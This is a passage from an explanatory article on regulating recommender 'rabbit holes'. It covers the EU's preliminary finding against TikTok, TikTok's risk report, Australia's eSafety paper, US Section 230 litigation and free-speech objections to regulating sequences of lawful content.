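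It does accept the central idea that permitted videos can do harm when watched in sequence. According to Martin, officials told reporters they had deliberately studied only videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos, which look harmless one at a time. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents. They concluded that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

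Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a large platform's engagement-based recommender. They have kept their testing methods secret so platforms cannot design around them. TikTok can inspect the evidence, but independent researchers cannot yet repeat the tests.

*EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations in Europe on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. The Commission also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular testing of the recommender. The demand about viewing time would change the business most, because TikTok learns so much from how long people watch.

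TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how the platform works. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok also said it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can now respond formally or offer changes. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of the company's annual worldwide revenue, though the Commission's earlier fines under the law were far below that limit.

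The law sets no deadline for a decision. This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). One earlier case, on advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok.

New legislation may bring change sooner for children. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule's effect will depend on how regulators interpret "solely", since a platform could add one survey question to its formula and leave the rest unchanged.

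A similar case about extremism would be harder to prove, because the Commission would have to show that recommendations create a serious risk of radicalisation. The evidence for that is more mixed than the evidence that feeds keep showing content on the same theme. The Commission's existing case on TikTok and politics, which followed Romania's 2024 presidential election, concerns coordinated accounts that may have exploited the recommender, not gradual changes in individual users.

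### Counting the wrong videos

TikTok's risk report for 2025 lists the repeated viewing of permitted videos as a risk called "Concentrated Content". TikTok groups this risk with several others, including dangerous challenges and excessive use, and rates them all together as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them.

Isola identifies a basic flaw in the evidence for that improvement. TikTok supports the lower rating with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that break no rule. If TikTok removed every banned video within a minute of upload, its removal figures would be perfect, and a teenager could still see 200 permitted videos about despair in a week.

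The report does not say how much repetition TikTok allows, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It also contains little about what users see after a first video, including whether later videos become more extreme. TikTok reports how many people use the controls it offers, but not whether their feeds change.

A relevant measure would be how often, and for how long, people get one video after another on a potentially harmful theme. TikTok could report this for users with and without dispersion. For political content, TikTok would also need to score the intensity of each video.

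### Australia's planned duty of care

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took a similar view of cumulative harm in its position paper of May 2026. It argues that a series of items can do far more damage than any one of them, even if none would be harmful alone, and that moderation cannot solve this. It wants platforms to test their recommenders continually and to rank content by qualities such as diversity or the authority of a source, either in place of engagement or alongside it. It also suggests having a person review content that is about to spread widely.

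The paper is mostly advice. Under existing law, the regulator publishes expectations about recommender systems and can require platforms to report how they are meeting them. The Australian government has also promised a *duty of care*, which would require platforms to take steps against foreseeable harms.

Much will depend on what counts as foreseeable. According to the paper, self-help content for young men often leads to increasingly extreme anti-feminist material, a pattern that resembles Caleb Cain's account. But the paper also cites the regulator's own research, in which many boys and young men were critical of such material and aware that algorithms were steering them towards it. A platform could foresee that some users will be harmed without being able to tell which ones.

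### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

In the United States, the dispute has mostly been about Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content someone else provided. Families of people who died have argued that choosing what to recommend is the platform's own act. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

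The families' argument succeeded in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after TikTok recommended a video of a "challenge" in which people choke themselves. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not block the whole lawsuit. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if she had searched for the video. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

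*M.P. v. Meta* dealt more directly with radicalisation. The plaintiff was the daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. In February 2025 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected her claims. It held that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it, which Section 230 protects. It also found that she had not adequately explained how Facebook's conduct caused the murders. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

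After a gunman murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and others, arguing that the companies had designed addictive products that fed him racist material. A trial judge allowed the claims to proceed in 2024, but a New York appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two in July 2025. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own speech. The two dissenting judges thought the claims were about defective products, and their dissent gave the plaintiffs a right to appeal to the state's highest court.

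Even if courts accept that recommending is the platform's own conduct, a plaintiff still has to prove that the recommendations caused the harm. Causation is easier to prove when a child copies a video than when a man commits murder after years of reading, searching and talking to people. Viewing records cannot show what the man would have done with a different feed.

### Objections to regulating a sequence

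If the law allows each video, it is not obvious why the state should be able to object to someone watching 50 of them. A grieving person may find sad videos comforting. The eSafety Commissioner gives the example of videos about relapse into an eating disorder, which help some people recover and harm others. A limit strict enough to protect some viewers would take useful videos away from others.

Uncertainty could make the restrictions broader than regulators intend. Nobody has established how many similar videos are too many, and TikTok cannot see exactly how the Commission tests its feed. A company facing a fine of 6 percent of its revenue might decide it is safest to recommend fewer videos overall about illness, war or immigration. The videos would remain available, but few people would see them because users find most things through recommendations.

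With political content, someone also has to decide which lawful opinions belong to a pathway. Fabbri and colleagues counted the "Intellectual Dark Web" as harmful along with the openly racist alt-right, so their method would add exits from a Joe Rogan interview just as it would from a call for a white state. A government with similar powers could class its strongest critics as the first step towards extremism.

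Supporters of regulation can reply that the current ranking is not neutral either, because companies already decide privately what to promote. They can also point out that some remedies do not require judging opinions. A rule giving users' stated preferences more weight than viewing time, for example, would apply equally to videos about cooking, socialism and nationalism. Demoting borderline videos, by contrast, requires judging their content. Dispersion could avoid this if a platform limited repetition of every subject, but TikTok applies it only to themes it considers risky.

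In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it applies its own standards to a feed. The Court left open whether that protection also covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A platform that adds safety rules to its ranking may therefore have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that simply follows engagement.
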